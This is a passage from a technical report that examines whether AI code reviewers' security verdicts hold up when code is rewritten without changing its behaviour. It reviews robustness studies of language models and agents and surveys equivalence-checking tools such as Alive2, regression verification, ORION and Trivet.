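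A flaw called Clangover shows why a rewrite must preserve leaks for a security verdict to carry over. It affects the reference implementation of ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging encryption keys designed to withstand quantum computers. The source code has no branch on secret bits, but some versions of the Clang compiler introduce one. To look for such flaws, an analyst may use a decompiler to translate the machine code into a more readable form, then check the result for leaks. One decompiler, RetDec, replaced the dangerous branch with an instruction that selects a value without branching. The checking tool then correctly reported that the decompiled program was constant-time, even though the machine code still leaked.

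The team examined ten common rewrites and proved seven of them transparent, including constant folding and the removal of branches that can never run. The other three can remove leaks:

- replacing a branch with an instruction that selects a value
- merging two branches that do the same thing
- deleting unnecessary reads and writes of memory

The unmodified RetDec decompiler caused the checker to miss most of the leaks in a set of 160 compiled programs. After the team disabled RetDec's non-transparent passes, the combined tool found every leak and raised no false alarms.

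A rewrite that is transparent for one security property may not be transparent for another. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues proved that deleting an unused assignment to a processor register is transparent for the constant-time property. But if the assignment was meant to erase a key, deleting it may leave the key in the register.

### Which judgements ought to be invariant

A reviewer's comments cover many kinds of question, and a behaviour-preserving rewrite should affect them differently.

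| Question for the reviewer | Should the answer survive the rewrite? | What the rewrite must preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Can some input make the program write outside an array? | Yes | Which inputs lead to such a write |
| Does the running time reveal the key? | Yes | How branches and memory addresses depend on the key |
| Does the password remain in memory afterwards? | Yes | What is left in memory |
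| Is the code easy to read and maintain? | Not necessarily | Nothing, since the rewrite may improve or worsen it |
| Do the names describe what the code does? | Not if the names change | Nothing |
| Is the code suspiciously hard to follow? | Disputed | Depends on what the suspicion is for |

Some comments fall under more than one heading. When Stack flagged a redundant check, programmers often removed it to make the code cleaner, even though it was not a bug. A reviewer could reasonably comment on such a check in one version of a program and make no comment on a version without it. An auditor should record this difference as a change in a quality comment, not as a change in the security verdict.

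Security questions need careful wording before two people will answer them alike. *CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026) collected 429 small C programs from compiler bug reports. For each program, two reviewers who had studied compilers decided whether a compiler had introduced a security bug. They used a written guide with three tests: whether the compiler caused the change, whether the change affected behaviour or a requested protection, and whether it mattered for security. They agreed on 86 percent of the programs, and the other 60 went to a third person. Since the reviewers sometimes disagreed even with this guide, a vaguer question such as "is this code secure?" would be an unreliable basis for measuring verdict flips.

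### Obscure code, names and comments

Human reviewers are right to be suspicious of needlessly obscure code. It is harder to check, so a reviewer who cannot follow it has less reason to approve it. It may also mean that the author is hiding something. On this view, an AI reviewer that becomes warier after a rewrite makes the code harder to read is working as it should.

Some of the most careful security code is obscure for good reason. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) notes that constant-time code is difficult to understand and analyse. A reviewer that treated obscurity as evidence of a flaw would penalise the programmers who worked hardest to avoid flaws. Moreover, in an audit, the auditor's rewrite introduces the obscurity, so it is not evidence about the original author.

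Much of the disagreement goes away if the reviewer reports separately on whether it can follow the code and whether the code has a flaw. The style of the code may affect whether the reviewer asks for a person to look at it, but should not affect a finding such as "This input causes an out-of-bounds write."

Names and comments are harder to set aside, because they are legitimate evidence of intent. In their shortest example, D'Silva and colleagues set a variable called `key` to zero at the end of a function, and a comment explains that this scrubs memory. Without the name and the comment, the line looks pointless, because nothing in the function's results shows that the value is secret or that anyone wanted it erased. A reviewer that ignored both would have no reason to object if a later change removed the line.

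The case against relying on names and comments is that the processor ignores them. A comment that a length is safe may be wrong because it is out of date or because its author wanted the change approved. Words can also cause false alarms. Pradhan and colleagues deliberately included 149 difficult programs that do not meet their definition of a compiler-introduced security bug. They expect a method that only recognises words such as "overflow" or "sanitizer" to flag some of these by mistake.

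These positions can be reconciled, because names can help a reviewer decide which property to check, while the code determines whether the property holds. For an out-of-bounds write, the reviewer hardly needs the names, because the property is the same in every program. For a leak, somebody has to say which values are secret. Ganz and colleagues ask programmers to label secret values in the source code, and an analysis tool then traces which other values depend on them.

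If a rewrite keeps the labels that mark which values are secret, an auditor can rename `key` to `k` and still expect the same verdict on whether it leaks. If the name was the only sign that the value was secret, renaming it removes information the reviewer needed, so a changed verdict is weak evidence of a fault in the reviewer.

### What an audit has to show

Let S(p) stand for the fact that a verdict is supposed to report about a program p, such as "some input makes p write outside an array". An auditor may demand f(t(p)) = f(p) only after showing that

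S(t(p)) = S(p).

To show that a security verdict carries over to rewritten code, the auditor has to name the security property S, state what the attacker can control and observe, fix the meaning of the language (including the compiler and its options), and show that the code satisfies S after each rewrite if and only if it did before. The label "semantics-preserving" does not establish that the verdict carries over.

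The evidence needed depends on S. Two-way refinement is enough to show that two versions have undefined behaviour on the same inputs, but not that they have the same vulnerability. Suppose one function divides by zero when n is 0, another writes past the end of an array when n is 0, and they agree on every other input. Both have undefined behaviour in C when n is 0, so each refines the other. But the first will probably just crash, while the second may let an attacker take control. An auditor could tell them apart by comparing them in a stricter dialect, similar to C⋆, that treats each kind of error as a distinct observable result.

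For timing leaks, the auditor needs a proof of transparency like those for the seven rewrites above. For secrets left in memory, the comparison must include memory that the program never reads again, which an ordinary equivalence check may ignore.

A chain of rewrites preserves S only if every step preserves the same S. If one step preserves only timing, another only memory contents and a third only array bounds, the chain as a whole may preserve none of them. Compiler designers face a related problem when they combine passes that enforce different properties, and *Secure Composition of Robust and Optimising Compilers* (2023) explains why the order of the passes matters.

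Identical compiled code is convenient evidence because it covers many properties at once. If two versions compile to the same instructions and data, they have the same overflows and branches and leave the same data behind in memory. But this holds only for the compiler and options that the auditor used. For example, a compiler that deletes the guard in `with_margin` may produce identical instructions for the versions with and without it, but a compiler that keeps the guard will not.

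## How often do verdicts change under rewriting?

Since 2020, researchers have compared many models' answers on a program and a rewritten version of it. Most of these studies reported how far a score fell, which is not the same as how often the verdict changed.

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no verdicts on a set of programs and then on their rewrites, and the right answers stay the same. Let a be the share of verdicts that go from right to wrong, and b the share that go from wrong to right. Then

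flip rate = a + b

fall in accuracy = a − b.

If rewriting the code changes 12 percent of a model's verdicts from right to wrong and 10 percent from wrong to right, the model changes 22 percent of its verdicts (the flip rate), but its accuracy falls by only 2 points. The flip rate can't be smaller than the fall in accuracy, so a published fall in accuracy gives a minimum for the flip rate.

Comparing a with b also helps separate the effect of rewriting from chance. If a model's verdicts on the same code vary at random between two runs, changes in the two directions are equally common on average, because both runs have the same expected accuracy. A high flip rate with a close to b may therefore be mostly noise. If a is much larger than b, chance is a poor explanation, unless the researchers kept only programs that the model had already judged correctly.

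### Naming functions in 2020

Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, tested three neural networks that guess the name of a Java function from its body. They trained each network on three datasets, the largest with about 16 million functions. They applied six rewrites, such as renaming a variable or replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop, and produced 2.8 million rewritten functions. They inspected samples by hand to check that behaviour had stayed the same.

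The output changed in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the network, the training data and the rewrite. In one example, the network code2vec correctly predicted the function name `compareTo`, but renaming one variable changed the prediction to `getCount`.

These rates are a poor guide to how often a reviewer's verdict would change. A network that can choose from a huge number of names has many more ways to change its answer than a reviewer that answers yes or no. The networks were also wrong far more often than they were right, and switching from one wrong name to another counted as a change. GGNN, the network that used information about how data flows through the function, changed only 2 to 9 percent of its correct names but 31 to 62 percent of its incorrect ones.

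### Labelling functions and comparing programs

A vulnerability detector gives one of only two answers, so its results are closer to a reviewer's verdict. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 18 models, from CodeBERT to GPT-5 Mini, on C and C++ functions. The rewriting test used a representative subset of the models and applied four rules to 23,144 functions, changing one place at a time, to produce 48,182 rewritten functions. The paper's description of the test explains the rules but doesn't mention compiling or running the rewritten functions.

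Average performance fell by 1.3 to 15.8 percent, depending on the rule. One small model, UniXCoder, lost only 0.1 percent on average. Li and colleagues suggest it was steadier because its original training included matching different representations of the same code.

In another test, they replaced variable names and text strings with neutral labels such as VAR0. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable functions caught and the share of safe functions cleared, fell by only 1 percent on average. This small drop is misleading because the models raised fewer false alarms but missed more flaws, and the two changes partly offset each other in the score.

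The other test changed only spacing and line breaks. Removing line breaks reduced the performance of the model PDBERT by about 6.9 percent, apparently because its training code had kept them. Some of the damage from rewriting may therefore arise because the code is formatted differently from a model's training data.

Xu and colleagues tested clone detectors, which decide whether two programs do the same job. They applied their 51 rules in sequence to one program in each pair, wherever the rules fitted. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported clones that are real with the share of real clones that the detector finds. Among 25 combinations of a dataset and a specialised detector that started with an F1 score above 90 percent, the score fell by at least 10 points in 21.

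A drop in F1 can exaggerate how many verdicts changed. On a set of Java contest programs, CodeBERT's F1 score fell from 94 to 20 percent, but only 25 percent of its verdicts changed. Most pairs in that set were not clones, and F1 does not count correct rejections.

F1 can also stay high when a detector barely recognises non-clones. On Java methods from real projects, the ASTNN detector still had an F1 of 89 percent after rewriting, even though it labelled 99 percent of non-clone pairs as clones. It was behaving almost like a reviewer that approves everything, and its F1 stayed high because most of the pairs were clones.

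Xu and colleagues also report how many correct verdicts became wrong and how many wrong ones became correct. Adding the two gives the flip rate directly. The table compares CodeBERT with four models that the team simply asked for a verdict, without training them for the task. (Jev, the last of these, returns a score instead of text.)

| Model | Java methods from real projects | Java contest programs | C programming exercises |
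|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 5.0% | 25.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.5% | 34.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.5% | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 28.3% | 12.1% |
| Jev | 3.3% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The evaluation sets differed between models, so small differences between rows mean little. The direction of the flips is more informative. On the contest programs, all of GPT-OSS-20B's flips went from right to wrong, which chance would not produce. On the methods from real projects, 3.5 percent went from right to wrong and 4.0 percent from wrong to right, and random variation could account for most of those flips.

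The team ran many of the rewritten contest programs and found no change in behaviour, so invalid rewrites probably explain little of the effect there. But these flip rates come from a severe test, because a program rewritten by dozens of rules in sequence may look unlike anything a colleague would submit.

### Revising code after a review

Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026) studied a task closer to code review in *Consistent or Sensitive?*. They looked at five tools that take a Java method and a human reviewer's comment, such as a request to check for a null value, and produce a corrected method. The tools used models of different ages and sizes: a small fine-tuned T5, a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, LLaMA 3.3-70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek V3.

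The researchers began with 2,032 real review comments and applied nine rewrites, one at a time, to make more than 10,000 variants. They compiled rewritten code and compared more than 100 methods with their variants by hand. They also applied each rewrite to the human programmer's correction, so that a tool's answer could still match it exactly. For example, if a rewrite put the method inside an error-handling block, the expected answer had the same block.

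The test set for each tool contained only cases in which its revision of the original code had exactly matched the programmer's, so every tool started at 100 percent. After the code was rewritten, the five tools produced an exact match in 75 to 88 percent of cases on average. The largest fall for any tool under a single rewrite was 45.3 percent.

Exact matching counts a tool as wrong if it makes the requested correction but also removes a redundant block. Pirouzkhah and colleagues therefore also used a looser measure, which accepts a revision containing every required edit even if the tool changed something else. On the 464 cases that all five tools had solved, the tools' average results over the nine rewrites fell by about 12 to 24 points for exact matches and 6 to 16 points on the looser measure. Many of the exact-match failures therefore contained the right correction.

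The choice of cases may also exaggerate the fall. A case counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded, and only solved cases entered the test. If a tool has a 10 percent chance of solving a case on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Its chance is still only 65 percent when it makes ten fresh attempts on the same code, so the score would fall below 100 percent even without rewriting. Rerunning the tool on the original code after choosing the cases would show how much of the fall comes from this.

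The team also tried to make the tools steadier by changing the prompt. They repeated the relevant lines of code, moved the comment into the code, or asked for step-by-step reasoning. A few combinations helped slightly, but most made the results worse.

### Predicting what a program returns

A reviewer often has to work out what code will do on a given input. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested this ability by asking 14 models what short Python functions from CRUXEval, a public benchmark, would return for particular inputs. They then rewrote the structure of the functions and, in a separate test, replaced the variable names with common but irrelevant ones from real projects.

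They ran each rewritten function on its original input and checked that the result was the same. This check is enough here because the model has to give an answer only for that input, though a single input would be weak evidence that the two functions are equivalent in general.

Scores for most of the smaller open models changed little. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 99.2 percent to 76.4 percent on the structural rewrites and 75.8 percent on the renamed programs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also started at 99.2 percent but fell only to 95.8 percent on the structural rewrites and 98.4 percent on the renamed programs.

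Another experiment by Spiess and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that rewriting caused the drop in GPT-5.2's score. They kept the original programs and inputs but added instructions and an example about data types and error messages to the prompt. GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.1 to 76.2 percent, almost the same as its score on the rewritten programs. It scored 79.6 percent with the old prompt and new inputs to the original programs.

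GPT-5.2 therefore did very well only when the program, input and prompt were all as published. It may have learned the benchmark's answers during training, but its recall would then have to depend on the prompt's exact wording. Alternatively, some setting may have differed between runs, since the team used each commercial model's default configuration. In either case, about 76 percent may be the better estimate of how well GPT-5.2 followed this kind of code, rewritten or not, under those conditions. Repeating the original test with the original prompt would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

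### Rewrites taken from real commits

Researchers designed nearly all the rewrites described so far. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) instead took theirs from changes that programmers had made in real projects. They tested agents, each made up of a model and a harness, which is the software that lets the model read files and run commands.

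They wanted to protect published code from attackers, who can use agents to search it for flaws. Many organisations lack the resources to search their own code as thoroughly. If rewriting slowed the attackers' agents, maintainers would have more time to find and fix the flaws.

The idea came from results on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent on successive versions of the same project, all with the same flaw, and it would succeed on one version and fail on the next. In Mongoose, a networking library, the agent found the flaw in one version but missed it in the next, which differed only by a small refactoring.

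To collect such changes systematically, the team started with a public dataset of 702,062 commits and kept 1,196 substantial ones in C and 851 in C++. A language model described the general kind of change in each commit, leaving out project-specific details. The researchers grouped similar descriptions and removed superficial changes such as renaming, which left 48 kinds of rewrite. They used the 21 most frequent, which concern the code's structure, error handling or speed. A coding agent then applied each kind to whole projects without being told where the flaw was.

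### Checking that the flaw survived

Each rewritten project had to compile, pass the project's own tests, and crash on an input known to crash the original program. If it failed any of these checks, the coding agent received the error messages and tried again.

Replaying the crash gives stronger evidence that the flaw remains than most of the earlier studies have, because it shows directly that at least one input still triggers the flaw, whatever else the rewrite has changed. It checks the security property S from the previous section, not only ordinary behaviour.

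Checking that a known crashing input still crashes the rewritten program does not show that the flaw is equally easy to trigger. Suppose any message longer than 64 bytes crashes the original program, but only messages longer than 4,096 bytes crash the rewritten one. A known crashing input of 5,000 bytes would pass the check, but the agent now has to find a much longer message to trigger the crash. If the agent fails, part of the reason is that the task has become harder.

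The project's tests are weaker evidence, for the same reasons as with refactoring. Most of the rewrites changed hundreds or thousands of lines in a typical project, so the tests could easily miss mistakes. Some of the 21 kinds of rewrite also change behaviour by design. For example, a program that starts checking a return value it used to ignore will behave differently when the call fails. Equivalence checking would correctly reject those two versions as a pair. Zhu and colleagues claim only that the versions agree on the tests, and they leave rewrites that are correct by construction to future work.

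### How far the agents' success fell

Each agent received the code without a description of the flaw. It had to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable program but not the repaired one, normally within $2 or 100 steps. The team made three runs for each rewritten version.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex harness, succeeded in 63.3 percent of attempts on the original projects and averaged 36.8 percent over the 21 kinds of rewrite. On six artificial rewrites of the sort used in earlier research, the average was 49.7 percent. Over all six combinations of model and harness, average success fell from 32.8 to 20.4 percent. But some rewrites made flaws easier to find for some of the weaker combinations.

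Even with four times the usual budget, GPT-5.6 Sol did about 20 points worse on rewritten projects than on the originals. With the reasoning setting at its maximum, it did 25.1 points worse. Another analysis covered 109 failed runs on six tasks that the agent had solved in their original form. In about 80 percent of them, the agent submitted an input that did not trigger the flaw and stopped with money left.

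Zhu and colleagues also let the agent rewrite the code into an easier form before looking for the flaw. When they told it which kind of rewrite had been used, its success rose by 25.9 points on average on artificially rewritten projects. The rise was only 3.5 points on projects with changes modelled on real commits, so a reviewer can't rely on undoing a rewrite that looks like ordinary development.

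### Reasons the fall may look too large

The researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex had already solved within 20 minutes at a high reasoning setting. They did this mainly to save money, but it left the test little chance of recording cases in which rewriting helps.

Suppose an agent finds the flaw in 50 of 100 projects. After rewriting, it misses the flaw in 15 of those 50 but finds it in 10 of the other 50. Its total falls from 50 to 45, a drop of 10 percent. Researchers who had kept only the 50 projects where the agent originally found the flaw would measure a drop from 50 to 35, or 30 percent.

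The bias is probably milder in this study than in the example. The team measured success on the original projects again under the normal budget and got 63.3 percent. Remeasuring removes the kind of error that affects the revision tools, whose starting score was 100 percent by design, but it doesn't restore the tasks that were left out.

The success rates may also rest on few tasks. Zhu and colleagues selected 186, one per project, but their analysis of how much code each rewrite changed lists only 17 or 18 samples per rewrite. If the success rates use equally few tasks, each task accounts for more than 5 percentage points. If, for example, the fall varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points, the margin of error with 18 tasks would be about 20 points either way. GPT-5.6 Sol's fall of 26.5 points would then be real, but its size would be very uncertain.

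Random variation between runs explains little of the average fall. The team repeated the test up to nine times on the original projects and six kinds of rewrite. Success on the originals stayed between 62 and 65 percent, and the gap stayed between 32.8 and 34.8 points.

However, a difference between two individual versions, such as the pair from Mongoose, is weak evidence of what a refactoring did, because runs on identical code can also have different outcomes. If every run had a 63.3 percent chance of success, two runs on identical code would differ 2 × 0.633 × 0.367 = 46 percent of the time. The true figure would be lower if the agent nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others.

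Memory may also have helped the agents. The projects are public and their flaws are known, so a model may have seen the original code, and perhaps the repair, during training. Almost any rewrite would make such knowledge less useful. One small experiment fits this explanation. The team applied four of the rewrites in reverse to the original projects, and success on the four tasks tested fell from 50 percent to an average of about 15 percent. If the rewrites had lowered success by making code inherently harder to analyse, one might expect the reverse changes to make it easier. With only four tasks, the experiment is weak evidence at most.

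### Crashing a program is not reviewing it

Even if the measured fall in success is right, we can't infer from it how often a reviewer's verdict would flip. The agent had to build an input that passes the program's earlier checks and reaches the flaw, whereas a reviewer only has to notice the flaw and describe it. An agent that suspected the right function but could not construct the input would count as a failure here, though it might have left a useful comment as a reviewer, so the fall in success could overstate the fall in detection.

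However, a reviewer that can only read the code might be more sensitive to how it is written than the agents in this study, which could run the program and learn from the result.

Every project in the study contained a known flaw, so the study did not test safe code. A rewrite might lead a reviewer to flag a harmless change, and this test would not detect that. The agents also searched a whole project, while a reviewer usually starts from a short list of changed lines. The reviewer therefore has less to search, but may still need code from elsewhere in the project to understand the change.

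The results imply that a rewrite which hinders an attacker's agent may also hinder the maintainers' own AI reviewer, since both have to follow the same code.

### Are stronger models steadier?

The problem might shrink without any equivalence checking if better models depend less on how code is written, and some results suggest they do. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate programs into Python and ran each translation against tests. Some of the programs were obfuscated, or deliberately made hard to read, as companies do to protect their code. GPT-4.1 passed 92.9 percent of the time with ordinary code and 90.0 percent with obfuscated code. CodeLlama-7B, a much weaker model, fell from 57.1 to 48.9 percent.

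However, Qwen3-Coder-30B improved slightly on obfuscated code, from 88.3 to 90.5 percent, and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B improved from 53.9 to 67.2 percent. Obfuscation is unlikely to have made the programs clearer, so the 13-point gain suggests that something else affected the scores.

Translation also requires little understanding, since a model can often convert a program line by line without knowing its purpose. The test used 164 short, well-known problems, and the model's input could include the original problem statement. A strong model might therefore produce the right answer without following the obfuscated code closely.

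Rabin and colleagues' results for early networks partly support the idea that more training helps. Renaming a variable changed 55 percent of code2vec's outputs when it was trained on the smallest dataset, and 42 percent when it was trained on the largest. But GGNN's rate rose from 28 to 32 percent with more data.

Zhu and colleagues found that the two combinations that did best on the original projects lost the largest share of their success after rewriting.

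| Model and harness | Success on original projects | Share of that success kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53.3% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 26.7% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 26.7% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 16.7% | 69.9% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10.0% | 62.0% |

These figures do not prove that stronger models are less steady. GPT-5.6 Sol had an advantage on the original projects because the researchers chose tasks that it could solve. That may be why it did better than the newer GPT-6 Sol, and may also have exaggerated its fall. Only the two OpenAI models ran in Codex, so the harness could explain part of the difference. For a model that succeeds only 10 percent of the time, a few lucky runs can change the share a lot.

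GPT-5.6 Sol also remained the best of the six models after the code was rewritten. Someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible should still choose the strongest model, even if its results depend more on how the code is written.

The other studies also show no steady trend with model size or age. In the clone tests by Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, flipped on 12.1 percent of the C programs, while the far smaller GPT-OSS-20B flipped on 4.3 percent. Among the revision tools, the small fine-tuned T5 kept 79 percent of its exact matches on average, slightly more than DeepSeek V3's 76.5 percent, and LLaMA 3.3-70B kept 88 percent. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had the same score on the original CRUXEval programs but very different scores on the rewritten ones, so a high score on ordinary code evidently does not show how steady a model will be.

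None of these studies tests a model released after October 2026, and none gives a deployed reviewer, such as Copilot code review, the same pull request in two equivalent forms. Copilot's additional models and tools could make its verdict steadier, or they could give a rewrite more ways to change it. The measurements on other tasks make it likely that some verdicts would change, but they don't show how often this would happen with a deployed reviewer.

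## Can equivalence checking handle the code that reviewers read?

To measure how often a deployed reviewer changes its verdict, a tester needs two versions of each pull request that behave the same. Alive2 can prove this equivalence for some small pieces of code, but it compares single functions in LLVM's intermediate representation. A reviewer reads source code, and the change it reads may touch a dozen files, call libraries stored elsewhere, query a database and edit a configuration file. The change may also be written in a language such as Python, which is not normally compiled with LLVM.

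Most pull requests are supposed to change behaviour, so the code before and after is not equivalent. The tester instead makes a second version of the new code and checks that the two are equivalent. The tester has an advantage over someone who checks arbitrary changes, because the tester can choose the rewrite, keep it small, and drop any pair that is too hard to check.

### Running two versions in lockstep

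Suppose a programmer speeds up `sum` by adding two elements per round, which is safe if the length n is even:

```c
unsigned result = 0;
for (int k = 0; k < n; k += 2)
    result += v[k] + v[k + 1];
```

One way to compare this with the original loop is to build a product program, a single program that runs both versions side by side. Here, each round runs the old loop twice and the new loop once:

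```c
while (k < n) {
    total += v[i]; i++;                 /* old version */
    total += v[i]; i++;                 /* old version */
    result += v[k] + v[k + 1]; k += 2;  /* new version */
}
```

If i = k and total = result at the start of a round, both equations still hold at the end, because both versions have added the same two elements. The equations also hold before the first round, when all four variables are 0, so the two versions return the same total for every even length. The product program reduces a claim about two programs to a claim about one, which ordinary verification tools can check. The hard part is deciding which steps to pair. If each round ran both loops once, the two totals would diverge and there would be no simple equation to prove.

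Regression verification uses comparisons of this kind to prove that a new version of a program behaves like the previous one. It usually starts with functions that call no others. Once it has proved that the old and new versions of a function are equivalent, it treats both as one unknown function that returns the same result for the same inputs. It can then compare the callers without analysing that function again, and continue up to the whole program.

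A checker can treat library functions the same way if their source code is missing, but this loses information. Replacing `max(a, b)` with `max(b, a)` doesn't change the result, but a checker that treats `max` as unknown can't prove that. Extracted functions cause a different problem because they have no counterpart in the original program. In the earlier refactoring example, the checker must first copy the body of `add_item` back into `sum`.

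Rose and Bansal (2024), in *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation*, use product programs to compare a C function with the machine instructions a compiler produced from it. Both versions must make the same function calls, in the same order and with the same arguments. This rule covers much of a C program's input and output, because C programs do things like print messages by calling functions. The rule also rejects a version that swaps two calls whose order makes no difference. The method does not support changes that span several functions.

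According to *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Rose and Bansal's tool validated 64 of the 72 functions in the compression program bzip2 at a low optimisation level and 54 at a higher one. This took about six hours of processor time.

### Compiling both versions and asking a solver

A tester can also compile both versions to LLVM's intermediate representation without optimisation, then use Alive2 to compare each pair of matching functions in both directions. If a pair passes, the two functions agree on every input for which their loops finish within Alive2's iteration limit. With a limit of eight iterations, a proof about two versions of `sum` would cover every list of up to eight numbers, but none longer.

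The proof also covers only the code that went into the build. C programs often contain sections that the compiler includes only for a particular operating system. If a rewrite breaks a section meant for Windows, the Linux builds from before and after the rewrite may still be identical. The tester would have to repeat the comparison for every configuration the reviewer is supposed to judge.

### Differential testing

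SafeRefactor uses differential testing, which runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results. The method only needs to run the code, so it works in any language and across any number of files and libraries, but it guarantees agreement only on the inputs tried.

*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies differential testing to whole pull requests in Python. The paper's system, ORION, works out what the pull request's author intended and which functions the change affects. For each of these functions, a language model lists which behaviour should stay the same and which should change. ORION generates tests from these lists and runs them on the code before and after the change. It then uses fixed rules and a language model to decide whether each difference is a mistake.

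One example is a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos. The change was meant to make it skip broken links to Vimeo videos. But the new check could not handle the special format in which yt-dlp stored Vimeo links, so it rejected working links too. Tests of the new feature alone would have missed this. ORION had listed downloading from working links as behaviour to preserve, and its test for that failed after the change.

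Fu and colleagues tried ORION on 154 pull requests, half of which had introduced an unintended change in behaviour. Its best F1 score was 0.61. A tool that flagged all 154 would score 0.67, but only because F1 doesn't count correctly cleared changes. ORION's results on 1,459 recently merged pull requests are more encouraging. It found nine possible bugs, and the projects' maintainers confirmed eight. It takes about 15 minutes per pull request.

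Part of ORION's task is to tell mistakes from intended changes. A tester comparing a program with its rewrite doesn't have this problem, because any difference in behaviour makes the pair invalid. But the tester still has to find inputs that reveal a difference.

### Trivet: a model writes the proof and Lean checks it

A proof also covers inputs that nobody thought to try, but writing one by hand can take an expert days or longer. Trivet, the system presented in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, has a language model write the proof. Lean, a proof assistant like Coq, then checks the proof with its kernel, a small core program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically.

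Consider a rule for unsigned whole numbers that replaces the test (x / y) * y ≤ x with "true". The rule is correct because division rounds down, so multiplying by y again can never give more than x. Alive2 could not prove this for 32-bit numbers within two hours, because its solver expands the arithmetic into a huge circuit of single-bit operations. Trivet proved it in 339 seconds. Its method has six steps:

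1. A conventional program translates both functions into Lean and states the theorem to prove, which is that the new function refines the old one.
2. The same program builds a scaffold for the proof by splitting it into cases according to what might be undefined. If y is 0, for instance, the original divides by zero and the replacement may do anything. The program proves such cases without a language model.
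3. The remaining cases become holes in the scaffold, each with an exact statement to prove. Some statements say that the two results are equal, and others that the new function adds no undefined behaviour. In this example, the hole is to show that (x / y) * y ≤ x whenever y is not 0.
4. A language model, GPT-5.5, fills the holes. Here it can use the fact that x equals (x / y) * y plus a remainder that is never negative. If Lean rejects the proof, the model receives the error messages and tries again.
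5. In parallel, the model looks for a counterexample. It proposes specific inputs, and a conventional program turns them into a proof that the rule is wrong. Lean checks this by calculating both results. The model gets five attempts.
6. Trivet stops as soon as Lean accepts a proof from either branch. If neither branch succeeds within its limits, the rule remains undecided.

When the model writes a proof that a rule is correct, Trivet also checks that the model has not changed the theorem, left a gap or added an assumption. The model's mistakes can therefore waste time but can't make Trivet accept a wrong rule, provided that Lean is sound and its description of LLVM's instructions is accurate.

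Liao and colleagues tested Trivet, which they built, on 148 rewrites based on real LLVM code, half of them correct and half wrong. Trivet settled 147 of the 148.

| Kind of rewrite | Settled | Mean time | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, without a loop | 60 of 60 | 11 minutes | $1.47 |
| Wrong, without a loop | 60 of 60 | 1 minute | $0.08 |
| Correct, with a loop | 14 of 14 | 29 minutes | $2.93 |
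| Wrong, with a loop | 13 of 14 | 2 minutes | $0.24 |

The costs cover only cases that the model could also solve without the scaffold. On the 60 correct rewrites without loops, removing the scaffold raised the mean cost to $13.23, and the model failed on 13.

Alive2 could attempt the 30 of those 60 that have a fixed number of bits, but ran out of time on ten. Trivet proved all 30. On 15 easy ones, though, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet typically took nearly eight minutes. It makes sense to try Alive2 first and use Trivet on what remains.

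Trivet would settle fewer than 99 percent of the changes in ordinary software. The test set consists of small pieces of integer arithmetic, and Trivet does not yet support floating-point numbers or instructions that read or write memory. It also handles loops only when the original code has a single simple loop and the replacement has none.

For such a loop, the model has to find a statement that holds in every round. In one example, the original code divides n by a, then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result. The replacement divides n by a * b. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the original gets 33 from the division and can subtract 4 eight times, and 100 / 12 also rounds down to 8. If q is the count so far and x is the amount left, then q + x / b, with the division rounded down, is 8 at the start of every round. The first two rounds start with 0 + 33 / 4 and 1 + 29 / 4.

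These restrictions rule out even the two versions of `sum` at the start of this report, because both contain loops and read from memory. Those two compile to essentially the same instructions, so comparing them doesn't require Trivet. In the case that Trivet left undecided, the rewrite used `x * n` to replace a loop that adds `x` to a total `n` times. This is wrong if `n` is 0 and `x` is poison, because the loop returns 0 without using `x`, while `x * n` is poison. The model did not find this counterexample in its five attempts.

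A fair test of a reviewer requires proving refinement in both directions, which might cost about $3 for a correct rule without a loop. One such proof covers every program where the rule's precondition holds, so the cost depends on the number of rules, not the number of test pairs.

### Proofs about whole programs

*Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* reports proofs about complete programs, though under unusually favourable conditions. The programs are smart contracts, which run on the Ethereum blockchain and often control large sums of money. Ethereum limits their compiled code, or bytecode, to 24,576 bytes. The Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), which runs this bytecode, also has a precise mathematical description.

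Language-model agents proved that the bytecode of 35 contracts, with 11,146 lines of source code in total, refines a readable specification of what each contract does. For each of the nine most difficult contracts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked for 6 to 35 hours, with one to six prompts from a person, and produced 0.5 to 3.7 million tokens. The finished proofs for these nine are about 20,000 to 200,000 lines long.

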